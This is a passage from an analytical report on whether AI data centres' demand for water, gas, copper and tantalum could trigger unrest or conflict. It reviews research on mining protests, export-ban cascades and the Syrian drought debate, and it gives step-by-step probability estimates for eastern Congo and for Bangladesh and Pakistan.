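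Pollution can cut off water as completely as pumping can. In February 2025 a dam holding acidic waste failed at a Chinese-owned copper plant in Zambia and poisoned a tributary of the Kafue River. The city of Kitwe shut off water to about 700,000 people. Zambia's president still won re-election the next year. In November 2025 DR Congo's government suspended a Chinese-owned copper and cobalt plant after polluted water flooded parts of Lubumbashi, the country's second city.

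Darin Christensen's *Concession Stands* (2019) applied a difference-in-differences design to several databases of protests and armed attacks to measure the effect of new mines on unrest in Africa. The chance of a protest or riot roughly doubled once mining started, but rebel activity did not increase. Protests also became more likely when the world price of the local mineral rose.

Christensen found little evidence that environmental damage explained the protests. The better explanation was that residents could not tell how profitable a mine was. When mineral prices rose, they asked for more money, and when the company refused, they did not know whether it could afford to pay. Higher prices led to fewer protests in countries that had joined a scheme for publishing mining payments. These findings are averages for a whole continent, so water may still matter a great deal at particular dry sites.

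Data centres will need an extra 0.7 million tonnes of copper in 2030, roughly the output of two mines the size of Las Bambas in Peru. Christensen's result therefore suggests more protest around two such sites.

### Why projects change and governments survive

Protesters at a data centre or a mine usually want something that the company can give them. It can cool with air, pipe in seawater or build elsewhere, and a government can refuse one permit without rewriting its budget. Meeting these demands costs far less than lowering bread prices for a whole country. Water disputes also involve fewer people, because those who lose their water live in one valley or district, while taxpayers elsewhere share the mine's revenue. Panama's 2023 protests over a mining contract spread nationwide only after they came to be about sovereignty and corruption as well as the environment.

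Strong governments can also choose which users lose water in a shortage. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigation on about a fifth of the island's irrigated land while chip factories kept running, and compensated the farmers. Few fragile states could afford such compensation.

### Does water scarcity cause war?

States rarely fight each other over water. Shira Yoffe, Aaron Wolf and Mark Giordano (2003) recorded 1,831 dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999, and two-thirds were cooperative. In *Dehydrating Conflict* (2001), Sandra Postel and Wolf counted only 37 violent disputes between states over water in half a century, 30 of them between Israel and a neighbour.

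Findings on civil war are more mixed. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to estimate how income affects war in Africa, and found that a five-percentage-point fall in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by half. Ciccone (2011) attributed the link between rainfall and conflict to unusually wet years before the fighting, not to drought. *Civil conflict sensitivity to growing-season drought* (2016), by Nina von Uexkull and colleagues, followed ethnic groups in Africa and Asia from 1989 to 2014. Drought generally had little effect on violence, but it made prolonged fighting more likely among groups that depended on farming or were shut out of power in very poor countries.

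These studies concern droughts that ruin harvests across whole regions. Even at 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre consumes only as much water as about 220 hectares of water-intensive irrigated crops.

### Where water would be more dangerous

A local project on a shared river can cause a dispute between states. Ethiopia, which was on the World Bank's conflict list, opened a huge dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025 without an agreement with Egypt and Sudan. It has sold electricity to bitcoin miners, and AI data centres would also need power day and night. Such customers give Ethiopia a reason to keep water flowing through the turbines, which if anything steadies the supply downstream. The dispute is mainly over who decides how much water to release in a long drought.

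India suspended its Indus river-sharing treaty with Pakistan in April 2025 after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Pakistan has set aside 2,000 megawatts for data centres and bitcoin mines. If they used all of it non-stop and evaporated 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, they would consume about 0.03 percent of the Indus system's annual flow. A single site could matter much more to a city. Han and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre in a hot climate may need more than 19 million litres on a peak day, enough to give 190,000 people 100 litres each. In Karachi, where many households already buy water from tankers, a data centre's demand would peak in the same weeks as everyone else's.

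The danger is greatest where people have no lawful way to object. In July 2021 Iranians in the dry province of Khuzestan protested over water shortages, and security forces killed at least eight people, according to Amnesty International. Before the war on Bougainville, consultants dismissed many of the landowners' claims about waste that the copper mine had dumped into a river. Landowners led by Francis Ona then began to blow up the mine's power lines.

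## How likely shocks are to spread from country to country

A water dispute at a mine or data centre usually stays local, but food, fuel and loans cross borders, so problems with them can spread. AI adds only a little to demand in most markets, so that demand would probably do serious harm across a region only through a cascade, in which a shock in one market or country causes further shocks in others.

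In a cascade, one country's losses, or its attempts to avoid them, make things worse for the next. A crisis can also hit many countries at once without a cascade. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 made fuel expensive in Bangladesh and Kenya in the same weeks, but Bangladesh's troubles did not cause Kenya's.

### Export bans that others copy

India restricted rice exports in October 2007 to keep rice cheap at home. Vietnam, Egypt and Cambodia had also limited exports by the spring of 2008, and the Philippines, then the largest importer, kept raising its bids for the remaining supply. Prices began to fall in May, after Japan signalled that it might release rice from its stockpile.

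*Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011) explains why restricting exports and cutting tariffs to keep domestic prices down is self-defeating. When exporters hold rice back, the world price rises. Importers then cut their tariffs to protect their own consumers, who keep buying as much as before, and the world price rises again. If every country shields its consumers to the same extent, they all pay what they would have paid if no country had acted, and importing countries pay exporting countries more.

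The effect depends on how much of a change in the world price each government lets through to its own market. If all of them let half of it through, a bad harvest moves the world price twice as far as it would if they let all of it through. If they let through only 15 percent, it moves the price 6.7 times as far.

For 2005–08, the two economists measured how far each country's domestic price fell relative to the world price, then took an average of the changes weighted by consumption. They conclude that this insulation caused 45 percent of the rise in rice prices and about 30 percent of the rise in wheat prices. The price of rice rose by 127 percent in total, and their figures imply that it would have risen by about 55 percent without the insulation. By the definition used here for AI's share, insulation therefore caused more than half of the rise in rice prices.

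The estimates include the effect of importers' tariff cuts as well as export bans, so the effect of bans alone was smaller. They also assume that farmers could not grow more in time, and the price data for poorer countries are incomplete. Rich countries insulated their markets much less in 2008 than in the 1970s, but they account for only 3 percent of the world's rice consumption.

AI might raise food prices by up to 1 percent by 2030, and the rise on the world market could be twice as large if governments shielded their domestic markets as they did in 2008. But governments restricted exports in 2007–08 because prices were jumping, and a rise of 1 percent over several years would hardly alarm them. AI's contribution would matter more if a failed harvest had already led governments to ban exports.

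Governments also seem to copy one another's restrictions on industrial materials, such as Indonesia's and then DR Congo's bans on exporting raw or partly processed ore.

### Shared inputs, lenders, refugees and weapons

A shortage can also spread through an input that many countries need. According to the Atlantic Council, Asian refiners ran short of crude oil after the Strait of Hormuz closed, and their exports of refined fuel fell from 3.54 million barrels a day before the war to 2.22 million in April. Countries that bought diesel from those refiners lost supplies even if they had never bought crude from the Gulf.

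Losing an input does far more damage than paying more for it, as Akimitsu argues of the materials AI depends on. Car makers could easily have paid double for the magnets that failed to arrive in 2025. AI's demand mainly raises prices and seldom cuts buyers off completely, except from equipment such as gas turbines.

Lenders can spread a crisis between countries faster than trade does. Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, and within months lenders who had lost money there, or feared losses elsewhere in the region, pulled out of Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Indonesia's currency lost most of its value. In May 1998 the government raised fuel prices, riots killed more than a thousand people, and President Suharto resigned after three decades in power. In 2026 money again left most Asian economies other than China's, weakening their currencies and making imported fuel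 even more expensive. An AI bust could cause a similar withdrawal if investors who lost money on data centres sold their riskier bonds, including those of poor governments.

Wars also spread through people and weapons. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Hutu refugees fled to what is now DR Congo, along with many of the killers. Rwanda invaded two years later. Fighters returning from Libya with Muammar Gaddafi's weapons helped start the 2012 rebellion in northern Mali.

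Most refugees, however, have nothing to do with fighting. Idean Salehyan and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found in *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* (2006) that countries receiving refugees from their neighbours were more likely to have civil wars. But Yang-Yang Zhou and Andrew Shaver (2021) compared areas within countries and found no sign that hosting refugees made conflict more likely. The armed men and weapons that cross with refugees are probably a greater danger than the refugees themselves.

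### When several systems fail together

In 2008, food and oil prices spiked and the banking system fell into crisis. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) argues that the timing was not just bad luck. In its account, stresses build up slowly in separate systems until each has little slack left. Because the systems are connected, they reach their limits at about the same time, and a trigger in one spreads to the rest. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) calls such entangled crises a polycrisis.

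As part of their argument, the researchers suggest that when petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, many people in American suburbs with long drives to work could no longer afford their homes, and that their defaults helped to bring down the banks. But American house prices had been falling since 2006, and the investment bank Bear Stearns had already collapsed in March 2008, so expensive petrol can only have made an existing crisis worse.

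The framework also gives no probabilities. Homer-Dixon and colleagues illustrate it with two crises that spread, but do not count the years in which several stresses coincided and no crisis followed.

Their distinction between two ways of combining causes is more useful. Some outcomes need every cause at once, as a mosquito-borne disease needs both the parasite and the mosquito, while others need only one of several causes. The fall of Sri Lanka's government in 2022 may have needed both expensive fuel and nearly empty foreign-currency reserves. But war, drought, an export ban or AI could each make a fuel or a metal expensive, so AI is rarely a necessary cause.

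### The drought and the Syrian war

The best-known recent argument of this kind links climate change to the war in Syria. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, estimated that greenhouse gases had made a drought as severe as Syria's more than twice as likely. They argued that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people, and that the newcomers added to strains in the cities where unrest broke out in 2011. Barack Obama, John Kerry and Prince Charles linked the war to drought.

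Selby, Dahi and colleagues checked each step in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017). They agreed that north-eastern Syria had suffered a severe drought, and that 2007–08 was its driest year on record. But most of western Syria, including Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, had above-average rain over the same three years. Only five of the 25 weather stations in the earlier study showed a drying trend, and those trends were weak. Rainfall in the region had always varied widely.

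The figure of 1.5 million drought migrants in Syria came from one short news report that quoted one Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect that the official meant people affected by the drought, whom the United Nations put at 1.3 million. The usual official estimate was 40,000 to 60,000 migrant families. By a rough calculation, these families made up 4 to 12 percent of the growth of Syria's cities between 2003 and 2010. About 1.5 million Iraqi refugees arrived in the same period. The government abolished fuel subsidies in May 2008, which more than quadrupled the price of fuel overnight, and fertiliser subsidies a year later. Farmers who depended on diesel pumps may have suffered more from the loss of subsidies than from the lack of rain.

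The link from migration to war had the least evidence. In 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, only one person said that migrants from the north-east had taken part in the early protests. Community leaders in Dara'a, where the uprising took hold, gave the government 13 demands. These included cheaper fuel and the repeal of new rules on land sales, but none were about drought or migrants.

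Other researchers objected to parts of this critique. According to *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 25 studies, the water specialist Peter Gleick said that there were too few interviews and that rainfall alone was a poor measure of drought. Kelley and colleagues maintained that the drought had set off the collapse of farming. Hendrix (2017) found their evidence on climate convincing but thought they had done very little to show that the drought caused the war.

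Later work has mostly weakened the case for this chain of events. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*, used satellite images to find that farmers had replanted nearly all the abandoned cropland by 2010. Another study in the survey used the brightness of night-time lights as a rough sign of where migrants had settled. It found more protest in Sunni Arab districts that had grown brighter, but the general link between brighter lights and protest disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences.

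Selby and colleagues object that nobody can disprove a statement such as "drought contributed to the war", because it doesn't specify how much drought contributed. They do not claim to have proved that drought played no part. The statement that AI contributes to instability is also impossible to disprove for the same reason.

### Two chains that start with AI

The Syrian debate suggests four checks for each step: whether the effect is large enough, whether it came in the right place and at the right time, what else could have caused it, and whether the people involved acted as the argument requires. The tables below apply these checks to the two most plausible chains of events from AI's demand to violence or unrest. Each percentage is a judgement of the chance that a step happens by 2030 if all the steps above it have happened.

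| From tantalum to violence | Low | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds at least 4% to tantalum demand | 30% | 80% | AI probably uses a few percent today, but nobody has measured it |
| This keeps ore prices at least 10% higher for a year | 30% | 70% | The rise is 17% if the elasticities sum to 0.25, but 4% if they sum to 1 |
| Armed groups' mineral income rises by at least 10% | 20% | 60% | M23's flat tax has not followed the price closely |
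| At least 10% more people die in the fighting in eastern Congo | 5% | 30% | Armed groups took over coltan sites after the boom of 2000, but that price rise was sixfold, and M23 also relies on Rwanda |
| Fighting spreads into Rwanda or Burundi | 2% | 10% | Refugees cross the borders, but the fighting has mostly stayed in Congo |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives a 0.1 to 10 percent chance that AI's demand noticeably worsens the war in eastern Congo. With the last step included, the chance that it also spreads the war to a neighbour is at most 1 percent. The evidence is weakest for the step from income to deaths, as it was for the step from migration to war in Syria. Nobody has shown that M23 launched an offensive because the price of coltan had risen.

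| From data-centre gas use to unrest | Low | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres raise the American gas price by at least 5% | 20% | 60% | Estimates run from 2 to 8%, and American output is growing fast |
| Bangladesh or Pakistan pays noticeably more for LNG as a result | 30% | 80% | Many contracts follow American prices, but Qatar's follow oil |
| The government cuts power or raises tariffs when it otherwise would not | 2% | 20% | For Bangladesh the extra cost is at most $120 million a year, less than a third of its fuel subsidies in March 2026 alone |
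| Large or deadly protests follow | 5% | 30% | Riots tend to follow large, sudden price rises |
| The government falls | 1% | 10% | Sri Lanka's fall also took a debt crisis |

Based on the first four steps, the chance that data centres' gas use leads to serious unrest in either country is between 0.006 and 3 percent. With the fifth step included, the chance that it brings down a government is at most 0.3 percent. The chances for AI alone would be somewhat lower, because AI causes only part of data centres' growth.

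### Why the products are not forecasts

Multiplying the chances of each step is less reliable than it looks, because the steps share causes. Suppose two steps each have either a 20 or an 80 percent chance of happening, and both values are equally likely. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the average chance that both steps happen is 25 percent. If both depend on the same unknown fact, the chance is either 4 or 64 percent, and the average is 34 percent. For coltan, one such fact is how quickly mines elsewhere respond to higher prices. If they respond slowly, ore stays expensive for longer and armed groups have more time to raise their taxes.

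The number of steps also affects the result. Splitting the path to an outcome into ten stages and giving each a 70 percent chance makes the outcome look unlikely, with a probability under 3 percent. The thresholds in the tables are arbitrary too, and the calculation leaves out a 9 percent rise in deaths, even though that would be a great many people.

Most importantly, causes other than AI can trigger the same steps. The mine collapses at Rubaya raised the price of tantalum far more than AI is likely to. Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024 after protests that began over quotas for government jobs, and no gas shock was needed. The chance of more violence in eastern Congo or unrest in Bangladesh by 2030 is therefore much higher than the products in the tables, which estimate only how often AI's demand would be the deciding cause.

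### AI's push beside past shocks

A comparison with price shocks that have already happened is a useful check, because it needs no guesses about the later steps.

| Market | Past shock | What followed | Likely push from AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | Asian spot price roughly doubled in 2026 | Blackouts, rationing, scattered protests | Contract cargoes 1–3% dearer by 2030 |
| Coltan | Price rose about sixfold in 2000 | Armed groups took control of more mines | +17% if AI adds 4% to demand, +46% if it adds 10% |
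| Copper | Price fell by about two-thirds in 2008 | Mines closed, but the governments of DR Congo and Zambia survived | +5% by 2030, or −3% if AI's own demand disappeared |
| Rice | Price rose by 127% in 2005–08 | Food protests or riots in 48 countries | Food prices up to 1% higher by 2030 |

Governments also act to soften large shocks. Gabbatiss counted 185 measures in the first weeks of the 2026 energy crisis, and 17 governments capped fuel prices. These measures suit a sudden price spike, but AI's demand will build up slowly and may last. A government that can subsidise fuel for six months may not be able to do so for ten years, although households and companies would have more time to adjust to a slow rise.

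### Reasons for concern

AI's electricity use could grow much faster than the forecasts used so far. If electricity use at data centres built mainly for AI kept rising by 50 percent a year, as it did in 2025, it would grow more than sevenfold by 2030 instead of threefold. That would require about 51 billion cubic metres of extra gas a year instead of 15. If all of that gas came out of today's LNG trade, the spot price would rise by about 40 percent, assuming elasticities that sum to 0.25.

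Tantalum would be affected more. If AI now uses 4 percent of the world's supply and its use grows at the same pace, it would need about 30 percent of today's supply by 2030. The price would rise by about a quarter if the elasticities sum to 1, or reach two and a half times its present level if they sum to 0.25.

Several shocks could also arrive together, and each would then raise the price more than it would alone, as in the earlier tantalum example. A government can run out of money in the same way if fuel becomes more expensive, the harvest is poor and lenders pull out, because each problem uses up some of the reserves it needs for the others.

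Concentrated supply makes such accidents more serious. Akimitsu measures concentration by adding up the squares of producers' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 when there is only one producer. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Gallium production scores close to 9,800, rare-earth processing 8,100 and cobalt refining 6,241, because China dominates all three. DR Congo's 51 percent share of tantalum mining puts that market at 2,600 or more. A war or an accident in one country can therefore remove much of the supply, whoever the buyers are.

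### Reasons to doubt it

AI accounts for a small share of demand in most of these markets, and buyers adjust when prices are high, as they did with rare earths after 2010 and with gas in Pakistan after 2022. Server makers could replace some tantalum capacitors with ceramic or polymer aluminium ones, though changing the designs would take time.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that crises often lead people to adapt, but argue that problems are now growing faster and becoming more complex, and that markets respond poorly to damage such as climate change because nobody owns the atmosphere. That argument is weaker here because tantalum, copper and gas all have prices, so a shortage gives people a financial reason to find more or use less. The researchers also note that close connections can help repair a failure. In 2026, Sri Lanka got replacement fuel from India and Russia through the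 same world market that had spread the shortage.

### What would change the answer

The gas chain would be much more likely if American gas output stopped growing while data centres kept expanding, because the gas to power them would then come out of exports. It would also be more direct if large data centres opened in countries that already have blackouts, as Pakistan plans to do. A fall in AI investment would be more dangerous if poor governments had borrowed heavily against high copper prices and lenders stopped lending to several of them at once. If a harvest failed and countries copied each other's export bans, AI's small effect on food prices would add to a real crisis.

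In eastern Congo, the estimate would rise if M23 replaced its flat fee with a percentage of the ore's value. It would fall if buyers insisted on tests to verify where ore was mined. It depends most on how much tantalum AI uses. If the few companies that make most tantalum capacitors published how much tantalum they sell in parts for AI servers, a measurement could replace the guess in the first row of the Congo table.
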